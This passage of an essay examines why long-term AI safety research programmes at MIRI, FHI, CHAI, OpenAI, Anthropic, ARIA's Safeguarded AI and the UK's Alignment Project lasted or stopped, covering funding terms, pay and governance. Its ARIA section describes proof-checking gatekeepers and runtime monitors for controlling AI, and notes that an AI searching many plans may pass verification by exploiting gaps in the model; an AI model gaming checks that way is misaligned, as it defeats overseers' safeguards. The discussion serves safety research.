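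Expecting AGI soon can also create urgency, even without commercial pressure. DeepMind's researchers think AGI may well arrive within two to five years, and they especially value work that would be useful by then. MIRI had no products and gave up its own theoretical research partly because its leaders thought time was short. An independent laboratory with the same forecasts might have made the same choice as Anthropic. Commercial deadlines don't always rule out such work either, since OpenAI has funded Gao's research while releasing models at least as hurriedly as its rivals.

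Anthropic could settle part of the question by publishing how many people and how much compute it gives to basic interpretability research over several model releases. If that share fell before each release and never recovered, deadlines would be the more likely cause. The choices of university researchers would also help answer the question. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has coauthors from Harvard, MIT and Tel Aviv University alongside Lindsey and Nanda, so academics in the field know the same disappointing results but have no products to release. If most of them also gave up on full explanations, slow progress would be enough to explain the change.

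Gao hopes that researchers can eventually produce a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. If they succeeded, and the method looked likely to work on larger models, slow progress would no longer be a reason for Anthropic's team to stay away from its original question.

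## British public programmes: ARIA's Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project

A government has no AI model to release, so in principle it can fund basic safety research without the deadlines that a company like Anthropic faces. Britain has tried this in two ways, and in both, most of the researchers work for universities, nonprofits or small firms. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) puts one person in charge of a programme built around a single idea. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a fund that has supported about 60 ideas.

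### How ARIA's directors work

An act of Parliament created ARIA, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology funds it. Lewin (2025), in *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA*, reports that the agency dates from 2023 and was inspired by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

A programme director at ARIA usually serves for three years, with a possible two-year extension. The director defines the goal, chooses the teams and sets their technical targets. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that the fixed term is meant to force directors to cut projects that aren't working and put more into promising ones. Giving one director this much control is attractive in a field whose experts disagree about what the problem is, because only that person has to be convinced of an unusual idea. But the work then depends heavily on the director's judgement, and three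 years is a short time for foundational research.

The first director of Safeguarded AI was David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, who had spent years working out how mathematics could guarantee that AI is trustworthy. After almost three years he became the programme's technical adviser. Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, took over as director in early 2026. ARIA presented the handover as normal, since it designs its programmes to outlive their founders. In December 2026, however, the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, didn't list Ammann or any other director. ARIA doesn't appear to have explained this, and the page may just be incomplete.

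### A proof before an action

Dalrymple's idea was that a powerful AI system would have to prove that its proposed action was safe, and a much simpler program would check the proof, so that people would not have to trust the system itself.

Suppose an AI system is going to control part of an electricity grid. Engineers first write a mathematical model of how power flows, how demand varies and how often lines fail. They then write a safety specification in the same mathematical language. It might require that the chance of a blackout stay below 1 per cent, or that the AI's plan raise the risk by no more than a set amount compared with doing nothing. The AI proposes a plan together with a proof that, according to the model, the plan meets the specification. A "gatekeeper" checks the proof and blocks any plan without a valid one. The gatekeeper would therefore require a guarantee, unlike LawZero's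 proposed guard, which would estimate the chance of harm.

One kind of proof gives every possible state of the grid a danger score, which is never negative and is at least 1 in any blackout. Under the AI's plan, the score must never be expected to rise from one moment to the next. If the score is now 0.01, the chance of ever reaching a blackout is then at most 1 per cent. Similarly, a gambler who starts with £1, cannot borrow and plays only games that are fair or worse has at most a one in a hundred chance of ever reaching £100. If the chance were higher, the gambler could make a profit on average by stopping at £100.

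Finding a suitable score for a large grid may be far too hard for a person. An AI system can search for one, and the checker only has to confirm that the score obeys the rules. People then need to trust the checker, the specification and the model, but not the AI that found the score.

### Where the £59 million went

| Part of the programme | Original plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Mathematical languages for models, specifications and proofs | 22 projects, at least seven of them closed by late 2026 |
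| Software and human-AI interfaces | £14.2 million for three to six teams | Continued with a wider scope |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one nonprofit | Cancelled in November 2025 |
| Applications | Physical systems such as energy grids and supply chains | Nine first-phase teams; second phase dropped; eight cybersecurity projects for £22 million |

The theory money went mostly to academics who study logic, probability and category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics about how structures fit together. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams from Edinburgh, Pisa and Tallinn, three from Oxford and two independent researchers. One of the Oxford projects, led by Sam Staton, received £682,000. ARIA also funded Vanessa Kosoy, who had worked on agent foundations with MIRI, through the Israeli nonprofit ALTER, but that project has since closed. ARIA wanted the theorists to write a single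 dissertation-length definition of the new languages. Academics usually publish separate papers under their own names, so this was a strong test of whether a director could make independent groups work together.

The programme's first big change came quickly. ARIA had offered to pay up to five teams to prepare full proposals for the £18 million machine-learning award over three and a half months. Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably choose none of them. He recalls in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the agency's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call.

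Dalrymple's reason was that the leading AI companies were improving faster than he had expected. He now thought their ordinary models could soon do much of what the nonprofit was meant to develop. ARIA moved the £18 million into the theory and software. The forecast has held up well. Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Google DeepMind's agents proved that the core encryption code of the messaging service Signal has the security properties the team specified.

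ARIA dropped its largest planned award at a late stage, which few funders could have done, and probably avoided paying for work that companies would have done anyway. But applicants had already spent months on proposals that ARIA never judged. A group deciding whether to depend on ARIA's funding would have to allow for another late cancellation.

ARIA made a second change in 2026, dropping the next phase of work on physical systems and turning to cybersecurity. The original plan assumed that governments and companies might agree to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers, but companies had since made such systems widely available. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. ARIA now wants AI agents to help build software that attackers can't break even with AI.

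The eight new projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code used on millions of Android devices. ARIA is taking further applications for awards of £2.5–3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack what they build.

Although ARIA has no products, it moved towards quicker results at about the same time as Anthropic's interpretability team. Its theorists kept their contracts and goals, so the long-term work continued. But the programme has moved away from its most ambitious question, which was whether people could safely let a powerful AI act in the physical world if the AI had to prove that each plan was safe. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann lists who will maintain the software afterwards as an open question.

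### Are verified models of the world possible?

Critics of this approach can accept the mathematics and still doubt that anyone could write the model. A proof covers only what the model includes, so *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats the match between the verified model and the real system as one of the main tests of such evidence. A grid model might leave out the possibility that a repair crew connects the wrong cable. An AI system that searches millions of plans may also find one that passes verification only because the model leaves something out.

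Building even a limited model takes a lot of work. One of ARIA's first application teams interviewed more than 80 people in the drug supply business to model how medicines reach patients. A model for a system that advises the public would have to predict what people do after reading the system's answers, and no existing science can do that reliably.

The specification can also be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translation from ordinary language into formal rules usually gets the grammar right but often gets the meaning wrong. For example, "keep the hospital supplied with power" might become a rule that is satisfied if any one circuit in the building is live. The AI could then produce a valid proof for a plan that cuts power to the operating theatre. The survey warns that checks built on such translations can give false assurance.

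Ammann's plan contains several replies. A model doesn't have to be exact, because it can include ranges. If engineers know only that a storm has a 0.1 to 2 per cent chance of cutting a line, the proof must hold for every figure in that range. While the system runs, a monitor can compare events with the model's predictions, and a simple backup controller can take over if they diverge. AI agents can also do most of the proving, which leaves people more time to examine the specification and the assumptions.

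Wide ranges make the method safer but less useful, since the gatekeeper will reject many harmless plans. A monitor helps only if trouble develops slowly enough for the backup to correct it, so it would not stop a plan that causes irreversible harm in one step.

The replies are strongest for software, because engineers can derive a program's behaviour from its code and a description of the machine that runs it. An earlier DARPA programme, which Kathleen Fisher led before she became ARIA's chief executive, used verified components in real systems, including a manned helicopter. They withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. With AI, such proofs now take much less work, as the work on Signal shows. But those proofs don't protect someone who is tricked into handing over an unlocked phone, because the specification doesn't cover that.

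Ammann suggests that for climate, epidemics and the economy, researchers may have to check whether a model is consistent instead of whether it is correct, which comes close to conceding the objection for those subjects. ARIA's stated reason for leaving physical systems was the speed of AI progress, not a failure of the models, so the programme has neither refuted nor confirmed the objection for those systems.

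### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. Its initial partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and ARIA. OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI safety institute joined later. By February 2026 its total funding had reached £27 million, of which OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, or about a fifth.

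The fund accepted applications from universities, nonprofits and companies anywhere in the world. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. In the first stage, applicants described the problem and their proposed solution in no more than 500 words. The published timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the first decisions, which is little time to judge more than 800 applications.

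The institute shortlisted 101 proposals. Each shortlisted team had four weeks to improve its plan and budget with the help of a "research sponsor", an expert in the field. A separate panel then assessed the full applications, and each of the project's funders could also score them by its own criteria. Sixty teams won grants, about 60 per cent of those shortlisted and fewer than one in thirteen of all applicants. The sponsors' help must have mattered most to newcomers, who may know their own subject very well but not what alignment researchers have already tried.

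Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Split evenly, the £27 million would give each project about £450,000, though the fund can provide part of this as computing credits. Amazon donated cloud computing for experiments that most academics could not otherwise afford. UK AISI also helps some researchers with computing outside the Alignment Project. The research group Geodesic reports in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) that its work was possible only because the institute gave it access to Isambard, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol.

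Some of the winners had little previous connection with AI safety. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives to AI. They are asking, among other things, what happens when designers can choose what a system remembers and forgets, which no employer can do with human staff. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying the procedure that adjusts a network during training. Ordinary procedures can produce strong models, but it's hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will settle on. Silverstein and Ganguli are testing one designed to settle on solutions with known probabilities, which might let developers steer training away from misaligned ones. The fund also made a grant to LawZero.

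There are few results so far. One early paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), studies a method that companies are already trying, which adds a stage of training before the final one to improve a model's behaviour. The paper, which Coefficient Giving also helped fund, appeared about seven months after the institute announced the grants. Quick experiments tend to finish first, so an early experimental paper isn't evidence that the theoretical projects are failing.

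### Milestones and monthly payments

The Alignment Project's choice of topics suits slow research better than its rules do. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* says most projects should last 6 to 24 months, with one year as the default. Applicants had to promise clear outputs, and the institute judges the final report against the agreed outcomes. Like other restricted grants, these awards make it hard for researchers to drop a question that turns out to be the wrong one.

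The institute also pays monthly in arrears, after the team reports on its milestones. A team that spends £40,000 a month has to cover at least the first £40,000 itself, and more if the institute takes time to approve the report. A large university can easily do this, but a new nonprofit may not have the money. The institute will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases. It does not negotiate its standard agreement.

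Public bodies have good reasons for such rules, since they must account for taxpayers' money. A government can choose a looser arrangement, as Britain did with ARIA, but ARIA's teams have to accept much closer management and the risk of a sudden change of plan.

The length of the grants is harder to defend. A researcher employed on a one-year award has to start looking for the next post within months. In February 2026, the UK Government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first awards and promised a second round that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. It doesn't appear to have given a reason. Teams whose one-year grants began around February 2026 will run out of money in early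 2027.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

*UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that the institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It launched the Alignment Project less than six months after the change, although the new name might have suggested that long-term alignment would lose out to more immediate threats. The fund is several times larger than the programme Cummings describes, which gave about £4 million for protecting hospitals, energy grids and other systems that use AI.

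The change of emphasis shows in how the institute describes the research it wants. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives two main questions: how to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security" even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. The second allows for a lot of theoretical work. A project on whose values an AI system should follow would fit less easily, but the grant to Bergemann and Morris, who are also studying how systems adapt to users' preferences, suggests that the institute interprets its questions broadly.

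### What public money adds, and who can take it away

Public money looked large beside private giving in July 2025, when Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the new fund with the roughly $12 million that, on its narrow count, Open Philanthropy had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the previous year. Coefficient Giving has since awarded $160 million to Resolution alone, which makes that comparison out of date. The two British programmes together come to £86 million, or about $115 million at the exchange rate Transformer used.

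Public money now matters largely because it reaches researchers whom AI safety donors might miss. A category theorist in Tallinn or an economist at Yale is unlikely to follow the forums where these donors look for talent, but universities routinely circulate government calls for proposals. Heads of department are also used to government grants, while they might hesitate over money from an unfamiliar foundation. It's too early to know how many of these researchers will stay in the field when their grants end. If most return to their old subjects, the programmes will have produced some useful papers but added few long-term researchers.

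The same government department is responsible for both programmes, and its priorities can change with its ministers. For example, Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* reports that employees of Britain's national institute for AI and data science accused Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, of threatening to withdraw the institute's funding unless it focused on defence. No similar accusation about ARIA or the Alignment Project seems to have become public. ARIA's move to cybersecurity would please a minister interested in defence, but Dalrymple's explanation for the move is plausible without ministerial pressure.

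ARIA's leadership has still changed quickly. Fisher replaced its founding chief executive in February 2026, around the time Safeguarded AI changed directors. In September its chair, Matt Clifford, resigned five days after starting a job at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that a government department had approved arrangements to manage the overlap, but that they lasted only a few days once Parliament took notice. A private foundation could have kept a chair with a similar overlap if its board accepted it.

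An act of Parliament established ARIA, so it is probably harder to abolish than a fund run by a department, but the act doesn't protect any particular programme. Safeguarded AI's theorists and the Alignment Project's grantees may therefore both need new funders by the end of 2027, even if no minister opposes their work.

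## Why the work lasted or stopped

By December 2026, six of the nine groups below had closed, changed their question or turned to quicker work.

| Group | Length of funding commitment | Who could end the work | Time on the original question | What ended or changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agent foundations work | Mostly two or three years; one large gift spread over more than four | Its leaders | 11 years, the first four as MIRI's main work | Leaders lost faith in it |
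| Alignment Research Center | Unclear | Its leaders and donors | Five years so far | Continues, with the question restated |
| LawZero | About 18 months at launch; two governments later pledged up to C$300 million | Its board and funders | 18 months so far | Continues |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Three years at first, then a series of grants | The philosophy faculty | 19 years, with AI a main subject for about 13 | Hiring freeze, then closure |
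| CHAI | Two five-year grants | The professors, the university or the funders | About four years closely, ten years loosely | Students moved towards language models |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | Four years, with compute reviewed every quarter | Company executives | Ten months | Too little compute; leaders left |
| Anthropic's interpretability team | None published | Company executives | About five years | Move to an 18-month horizon |
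| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | One programme, due to end in late 2027 | The agency and the programme director | About three years | Fast AI progress; turn to cybersecurity |
| The Alignment Project | Usually one year per grant | UK AISI and ministers | Under a year so far | First grants run out in early 2027 |

How long a group works on a question depends on how broadly the question is defined. In its 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI says it focused on technical research for about 22 years, from 2000 to about 2022. A MIRI strategy update uses finer divisions, under which agent foundations was the institute's main work for only four years, from 2013 to 2017.

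The promised length of funding was a poor predictor of how long the work lasted. FHI started with money for three years and stayed open for 19, while OpenAI promised four years of compute and disbanded the team within a year. In most cases, the group's own leaders, its employer or its host institution decided to end the work. No philanthropic funder ended any of this research by refusing to renew a grant.

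### Organisations, questions and researchers

Research on a question can stop while the organisation behind it survives, or continue after that organisation closes. MIRI has about three years' spending in reserve but no longer has an agent foundations team. The Future of Humanity Institute has closed, but work on its questions continues. In its closing statement, the institute said that AI companies, government agencies, nonprofits and specialised research centres were now pursuing topics that had once struggled at the margins of a single philosophy department.

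Researchers can also carry an interest from one employer to another. Sandberg's history of FHI has a photograph of Jan Leike working there on technical AI safety in 2016. In 2023, Leike was leading OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever. But researchers who stay in the field don't necessarily keep working on the same question. Most of CHAI's former students stopped working on assistance games, whereas Abram Demski left MIRI and continued, without a salary, on almost exactly the problem he had worked on there.

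MIRI survived as an organisation and FHI did not, but FHI may have been more successful at keeping its research questions alive. MIRI would not count dropping a question as a failure. In its strategy update, it argues for dropping any old idea that proves mistaken. That rule is sensible for an institute that wants AI to go well and sees mathematics as one possible means, but a donor who wants the mathematics finished needs to know who would continue the work if the institute changed its mind.

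### Money

In most cases, research stopped while money was still available, so a lack of money doesn't explain why it ended. MIRI gave up its 2017 programme in the year of its highest spending, FHI closed after leaving much of its largest grant unspent, and ARIA cancelled an £18 million award that it could afford. The Superalignment team was short of compute, but its employer had the chips and chose to use them for other things.

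Open Philanthropy gave MIRI growing support despite doubting MIRI's research. It granted $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017, $2.65 million in February 2019 (over two years) and $7.7 million in 2020, for a total of about $14.6 million. Over the same period MIRI cut back one research programme and abandoned another.

Every group in the table found some money, so these cases can't show that money is unimportant. Groups that never found a funder left little history to study. Lack of money also affected what funded researchers did, as when FHI's staff took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. But once a group could pay its staff, extra money did little to keep it on its original question.

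The terms of a grant may matter more than its size, particularly what happens to a researcher whose first results are poor. The best evidence on this comes from biology.

### Biologists who could afford to fail

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work. They strongly advised him to drop the third, a method of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he had not got strong results in time. He got them within four years, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for the work.

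Few scientists would take that gamble. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested whether more would take it on better terms. It compared scientists who relied on NIH grants with scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical research in the United States.

A typical NIH grant paid for a specified project for three to five years. The scientist had to plan experiments far ahead, and the money stopped if reviewers did not renew the grant. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chose people instead of projects, usually appointed them for five years and let them change direction freely. It also gave them detailed criticism from eminent scientists. Anyone it dropped received money for two more years, so they could look for other support without closing their laboratory.

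The Howard Hughes Medical Institute was also more forgiving at first in practice. About 15 per cent of its scientists lost their appointments at the first review, and publication records made no detectable difference to who stayed. At the second review, 28 per cent of those remaining lost theirs, and scientists with more highly cited papers were clearly more likely to stay. About six in ten got through both reviews.

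These terms follow a theory by Gustavo Manso, one of the three economists. A funder who wants people to try new things should tolerate early failure, reward success later and tell researchers along the way how they are doing. The funder must also be able to keep its word, because a scientist will choose the risky project only if she believes the money will continue after two bad years, even if stopping it would then look sensible.

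The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints only scientists who are already outstanding, so comparing them with ordinary grant holders would have been unfair. Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 and compared them with a group drawn from 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in similar fields. They excluded four Howard Hughes scientists who were too successful to match with anyone and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of being appointed.

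For prize winners who were not appointed as Howard Hughes scientists, the study estimated the chance of appointment from earlier highly cited papers, grant income and other characteristics. It gave more weight to those with a higher chance, so someone with a 50 per cent chance counted nine times as much as someone with a 10 per cent chance. It then compared how much the output of the appointed scientists and the prize winners changed after the appointments.

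Appointment to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 per cent. Papers among the most cited 5 per cent in the field rose by 55 per cent, and those among the top 1 per cent by 97 per cent. The scientists' work covered newer topics and overlapped less with their earlier research. They also had more failures, publishing 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their least cited paper from before the appointment. If the institute had merely picked the best scientists, one would expect more successes but not more failures.

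The two groups produced similar amounts of work for the first three years, and the Howard Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. Many AI safety grants last three years or less, and a funder that compared the two groups at the end of a three-year grant would have concluded that the better terms made no difference.

The study has weaknesses that its authors acknowledge. The appointments weren't random, so the selection panel may have been good at spotting people who were about to do something new. Howard Hughes also gave its scientists a lot of money, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists. Since the long appointments, freedom, expert criticism and money all came together, the study can't show how much each contributed.

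The evidence from the Howard Hughes scientists is even weaker when applied to AI safety. Biologists largely agree on whether an experiment has worked, so citations are at least a rough measure of good research. In a field whose experts disagree about what the problem is, a paper may be cited because it is fashionable. The Howard Hughes scientists had already run their own laboratories and kept their university posts, while many AI safety researchers are early in their careers and have no other job to return to. A funder who expects AGI in three years would also gain little from an improvement that takes five years to appear.

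The theory fits parts of the AI safety record. OpenAI made a four-year promise that its executives could reconsider every quarter, so the Superalignment team had little reason to believe it. MIRI had patient donors when it began its 2017 programme, but it kept the results private and so lost much of the outside criticism that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute supplied. CHAI's arrangement is the closest to the institute's, because a funder twice gave an established professor five years of support. The centre is still open.

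But the Howard Hughes scientists used their freedom to change direction. CHAI's students also changed direction when language models became important. A grant that allows this freedom may therefore produce better research without keeping anyone on the original question for ten years. A funder who wants that question answered would have to find people who already care about it more than anything else they could study.

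### Pay and the movement of staff

Even a patient funder can't keep a project going if the staff leave for better pay. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021, using publication records and US Census employment data. In 2001, the best-paid 1 per cent earned at least $595,000 a year in industry and $301,000 in universities. By 2021, those thresholds had risen to $1.94 million in industry but only $392,000 in universities, after adjusting for inflation.

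Some recent offers are far higher. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years, more than one and a half times Coefficient Giving's whole grant to Resolution. The researcher had co-founded a company that trained AI agents to use computers, so the offer is weak evidence of what a safety theorist could earn. But it suggests why a nonprofit can't hope to match what a company will pay for someone it really wants.

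As pay rose, the share of researchers leaving universities each year grew from 2.2 to 3.4 per cent during the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4 per cent in 2010 to 6.6 per cent in 2021. If a university group of young researchers lost people at that rate, about half of its original members would be gone within ten years. It would lose still more as people moved to other universities or their contracts ended.

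Akcigit and colleagues also compared people who left universities with similar people who moved between universities. By the third year, relative to the second group, those who left were earning 63 per cent more and publishing 64 per cent fewer papers. A researcher may therefore continue with a question at a company but publish much less about it. These figures are averages, and Anthropic's interpretability team is an exception, since it has published a great deal.

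The study uses data that stop in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and counts every employer other than a university as industry. By that definition, 12 of the 15 former CHAI students whose employers are known went into industry, although five of the 12 work for nonprofits. The study's figures therefore can't show how often companies hire people away from nonprofits such as MIRI or ARC.

In these cases, staff usually left after their work had lost support, so pay was not the main reason the work stopped. MIRI's agent foundations team left when its leaders withdrew their backing. FHI shrank after the faculty stopped it from replacing staff. Leike resigned from a company that could pay more than any nonprofit. By Sandberg's account, FHI's governance programme left Oxford to escape the faculty's restrictions and then continued as a nonprofit.

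Pay may still explain why many of these groups were small and struggled to replace senior people. Someone who took a company job instead of applying to ARC or FHI doesn't appear in the history of either.

### Founders and funders

Founders can matter because they understand the research best or because they protect the people doing it. ARC continued to make progress when it lost Paul Christiano for about two years, since its other theorists understood his idea well enough to extend it. The Superalignment team also had capable researchers when it lost Sutskever, but most of the sources who spoke to Kahn said it then found compute even harder to get. A group can train other researchers to continue a founder's work, but it is much harder to give them a co-founder's influence over executives.

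A founder can also end the research without leaving. MIRI's strategy update included a dissenting note from someone at the institute who thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. The writer wanted to hire more people for experimental work and use the institute's experience of agent foundations to develop theory that could help regulators. MIRI's leaders decided otherwise, and the agent foundations team closed later that year.

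Dependence on a single funder carries a similar risk, although none of these cases ended because of it. Open Philanthropy said that it aimed to provide about half of MIRI's annual budget. If a group with two years' spending in reserve loses its only funder, it has two years to find another. If the funder paid half the budget and the other donors stay, the reserve lasts four years. A group with several donors has to spend time persuading them that its work is worth paying for, but it can ask the others for help if one leaves.

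*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five main supporters and says that having several funders helps FAR.AI offer long-term jobs, stay independent and build programmes that last beyond one funding cycle. FAR.AI planned to expand its research team from 15 to more than 30 people.

Having several funders may protect FAR.AI less than it appears to. FAR.AI did not say how much each supporter gave, so one could be providing most of the money. One supporter, the AI Safety Fund, is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the companies whose safety practices FAR.AI hopes to influence. Two others, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have both drawn on Dustin Moskovitz's fortune since 2026. FAR.AI has existed only since 2022, so it is too early to know how it would cope if its largest funder left.

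A group that relies on a host institution or employer can continue only as long as that institution or employer allows it, however many donors the group has. More funders would therefore not have kept FHI or the Superalignment team going.

### Why the cases can't isolate organisational form

Three cases are weak evidence that companies abandon long-term research and other organisations don't. OpenAI disbanded its team, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both turned their interpretability teams towards more practical work. But if half of all long-term programmes stopped or changed within five years, whoever ran them, three company teams would all do so one time in eight by chance. Someone who looked for such a pattern in several kinds of organisation would be fairly likely to find one.

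The groups also differ in many ways besides their form. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak and the Superalignment team about 25, while ARC has stayed much smaller. FHI opened in 2005, when few people expected advanced AI soon, but many did by the time LawZero opened in 2025. As an independent nonprofit with the same director, FHI would have avoided the faculty's hiring freeze but might still have had trouble managing its growth.

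Timing could explain much of why the work lasted or stopped. MIRI and CHAI have very different structures, yet work at both changed after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Anthropic's researchers and ARIA's programme directors both turned to quicker work in 2025 and 2026, as AI advanced faster than many of them had expected. Someone studying only one organisation can mistake the effect of an event that affected all of them for a weakness of that organisation.

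The nine cases are not independent of one another. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI, FHI, CHAI and LawZero, so its preferences affected at least four of them. Christiano reviewed MIRI's research before founding ARC. Many of the people involved read the same forecasts and talked to one another, so they could easily have made the same mistakes.

The sample also favors prominent groups, because journalists and former staff wrote about those that were famous, well funded or the subject of a dispute. A group that failed in its first year would be missing, and so would three mathematicians who have worked quietly on one problem since 2010. Four of the nine cases are too recent or too unsettled to have a clear outcome. LawZero, for example, is less than ten years old, so its survival can't yet count as evidence that its structure works.

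FHI and the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional institute in the same faculty, offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Both closed, which suggests that the cause lay with their host, but two cases are weak evidence.

A large funder could get better evidence by assigning grant lengths at random. It could take 60 similar groups it already intended to support, randomly choose 30 for five-year grants, and give the others two-year grants that they could apply to renew. Both sets would have to receive the same amount per year. Judging by the Howard Hughes results, the funder would have to wait at least five years before comparing them, and it would still need to agree with its critics on what counts as good research.

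### When an organisation should close

Some organisations should not last. Sandberg compares FHI to a greenhouse. Its researchers looked for neglected subjects, showed that progress on them was possible, attracted other people and left each subject once it could survive elsewhere. They stopped working on human enhancement, for example, while academics and the public were still very interested in it. In 2012 FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped to start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and became its first executive director.

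The same reasoning can apply to a whole institute. Once others have taken up its questions, an institute may continue mainly because it has staff to pay and a reputation to protect. Sandberg warns that such organisations become "self-perpetuating users of resources" and prevent new ones from growing. This matters in a field with few experienced researchers and few people able to judge grants, because capable staff who stay at an institute with nothing urgent left to do could have started new ones.

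The argument is a little convenient in FHI's case, since the university closed it against its researchers' wishes. Sandberg also describes FHI as a stable place where researchers in new fields often came to discuss their work, and separate successors may not replace that.

It can also be hard to tell whether others have taken up a question. AI companies now employ many people to work on AI risk, but a company may study only the part of a problem that affects its next model. Before closing, an institute's leaders could ask who is paying people to work on the same question and how long that money will last. By 2024, FHI's leaders could have pointed to GovAI, which had continued FHI's governance research with its own staff and funding. MIRI's leaders could not have given a similar answer about agent foundations research when that team left in June 2024, since its members had no shared employer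 and Demski still had no funding a month later.

Keeping an organisation open because nobody else would do its work protects bad research questions as well as neglected ones. Others may avoid a question because it is too early to study, too difficult, or was never worth asking. Leaders therefore risk losing a line of research that nobody will restart if they close the organisation, or spending another ten years on a mistake if they keep it open.

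## Which questions each kind of organisation studies

A university lets its professors choose their projects, while a company can tell its researchers what to work on. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) modelled this difference in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, using a new drug as their main example. They concluded that freedom works best at the start of a long line of research and direction works best near the end. If the same holds in AI safety, closing a university institute or a theory nonprofit could leave some questions unstudied, because no company would start on them.

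### Freedom or direction

In the model, a line of research has several stages and pays off only if every stage succeeds. At each stage, a scientist can work on the useful project, which succeeds with probability p, or on something else, which never moves the line forward. Scientists who can choose will prefer the useful project with probability α. Having to work on the project they like less bothers them as much as losing z in pay.

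A university lets its scientists choose their projects and pays them the basic wage, R. A company always orders the useful project. Its scientists would rather do something else with probability 1 − α, so it has to offer them (1 − α)z extra. If V is the value of getting through the stage and p is the chance that the useful project succeeds, freedom is worth αpV − R and direction is worth pV − R − (1 − α)z. Direction is better whenever pV, the expected gain from the useful project, is greater than z, the scientists' dislike of doing it under orders.

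Suppose the research has three stages and success at the last one is worth 100. Let p = 0.3, α = 0.5, z = 5 and R = 0.3, so a university pays 0.3 and a company pays 2.8. The calculation starts from the last stage because an early success has value only through the work that can follow it.

| Stage | Value of success | Worth under freedom | Worth under direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 100 | 14.7 | 27.2 |
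| Second | 27.2 | 3.78 | 5.36 |
| First | 5.36 | 0.50 | −1.19 |

A company would lose money by funding the first stage of the research, though it would be willing to take over afterwards. The first stage is worth funding only where scientists accept low pay in return for the freedom to choose what they work on. It is worth funding there despite a 50% chance that they will work on something else.

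The example favours universities by making company scientists more than nine times as expensive. In the model, freedom can make an earlier stage worthwhile only if α, the probability that an academic chooses the useful project without being told to, is greater than the university wage divided by the company wage. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of job offers to new biologists that found companies paid roughly 20–30 per cent more. If the difference were 25 per cent, α would have to be more than 80 per cent. The economists reply that some scientists would refuse a company job at any wage, and that companies also have to pay supervisors. By 2021, the best-paid AI researchers in industry earned about five times as much as the best-paid in universities. At that ratio the threshold would be 20 per cent, although those figures compare different people.

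The basic model treats the other project as wasted time. In a second version, the other project can open new lines of research, which strengthens the case for freedom. If it has a 10 per cent chance at the second stage of opening a line worth 40, freedom is worth 5.78 and direction 5.36, so the university should keep the work for longer. The Howard Hughes biologists moved into newer topics when they had this freedom.

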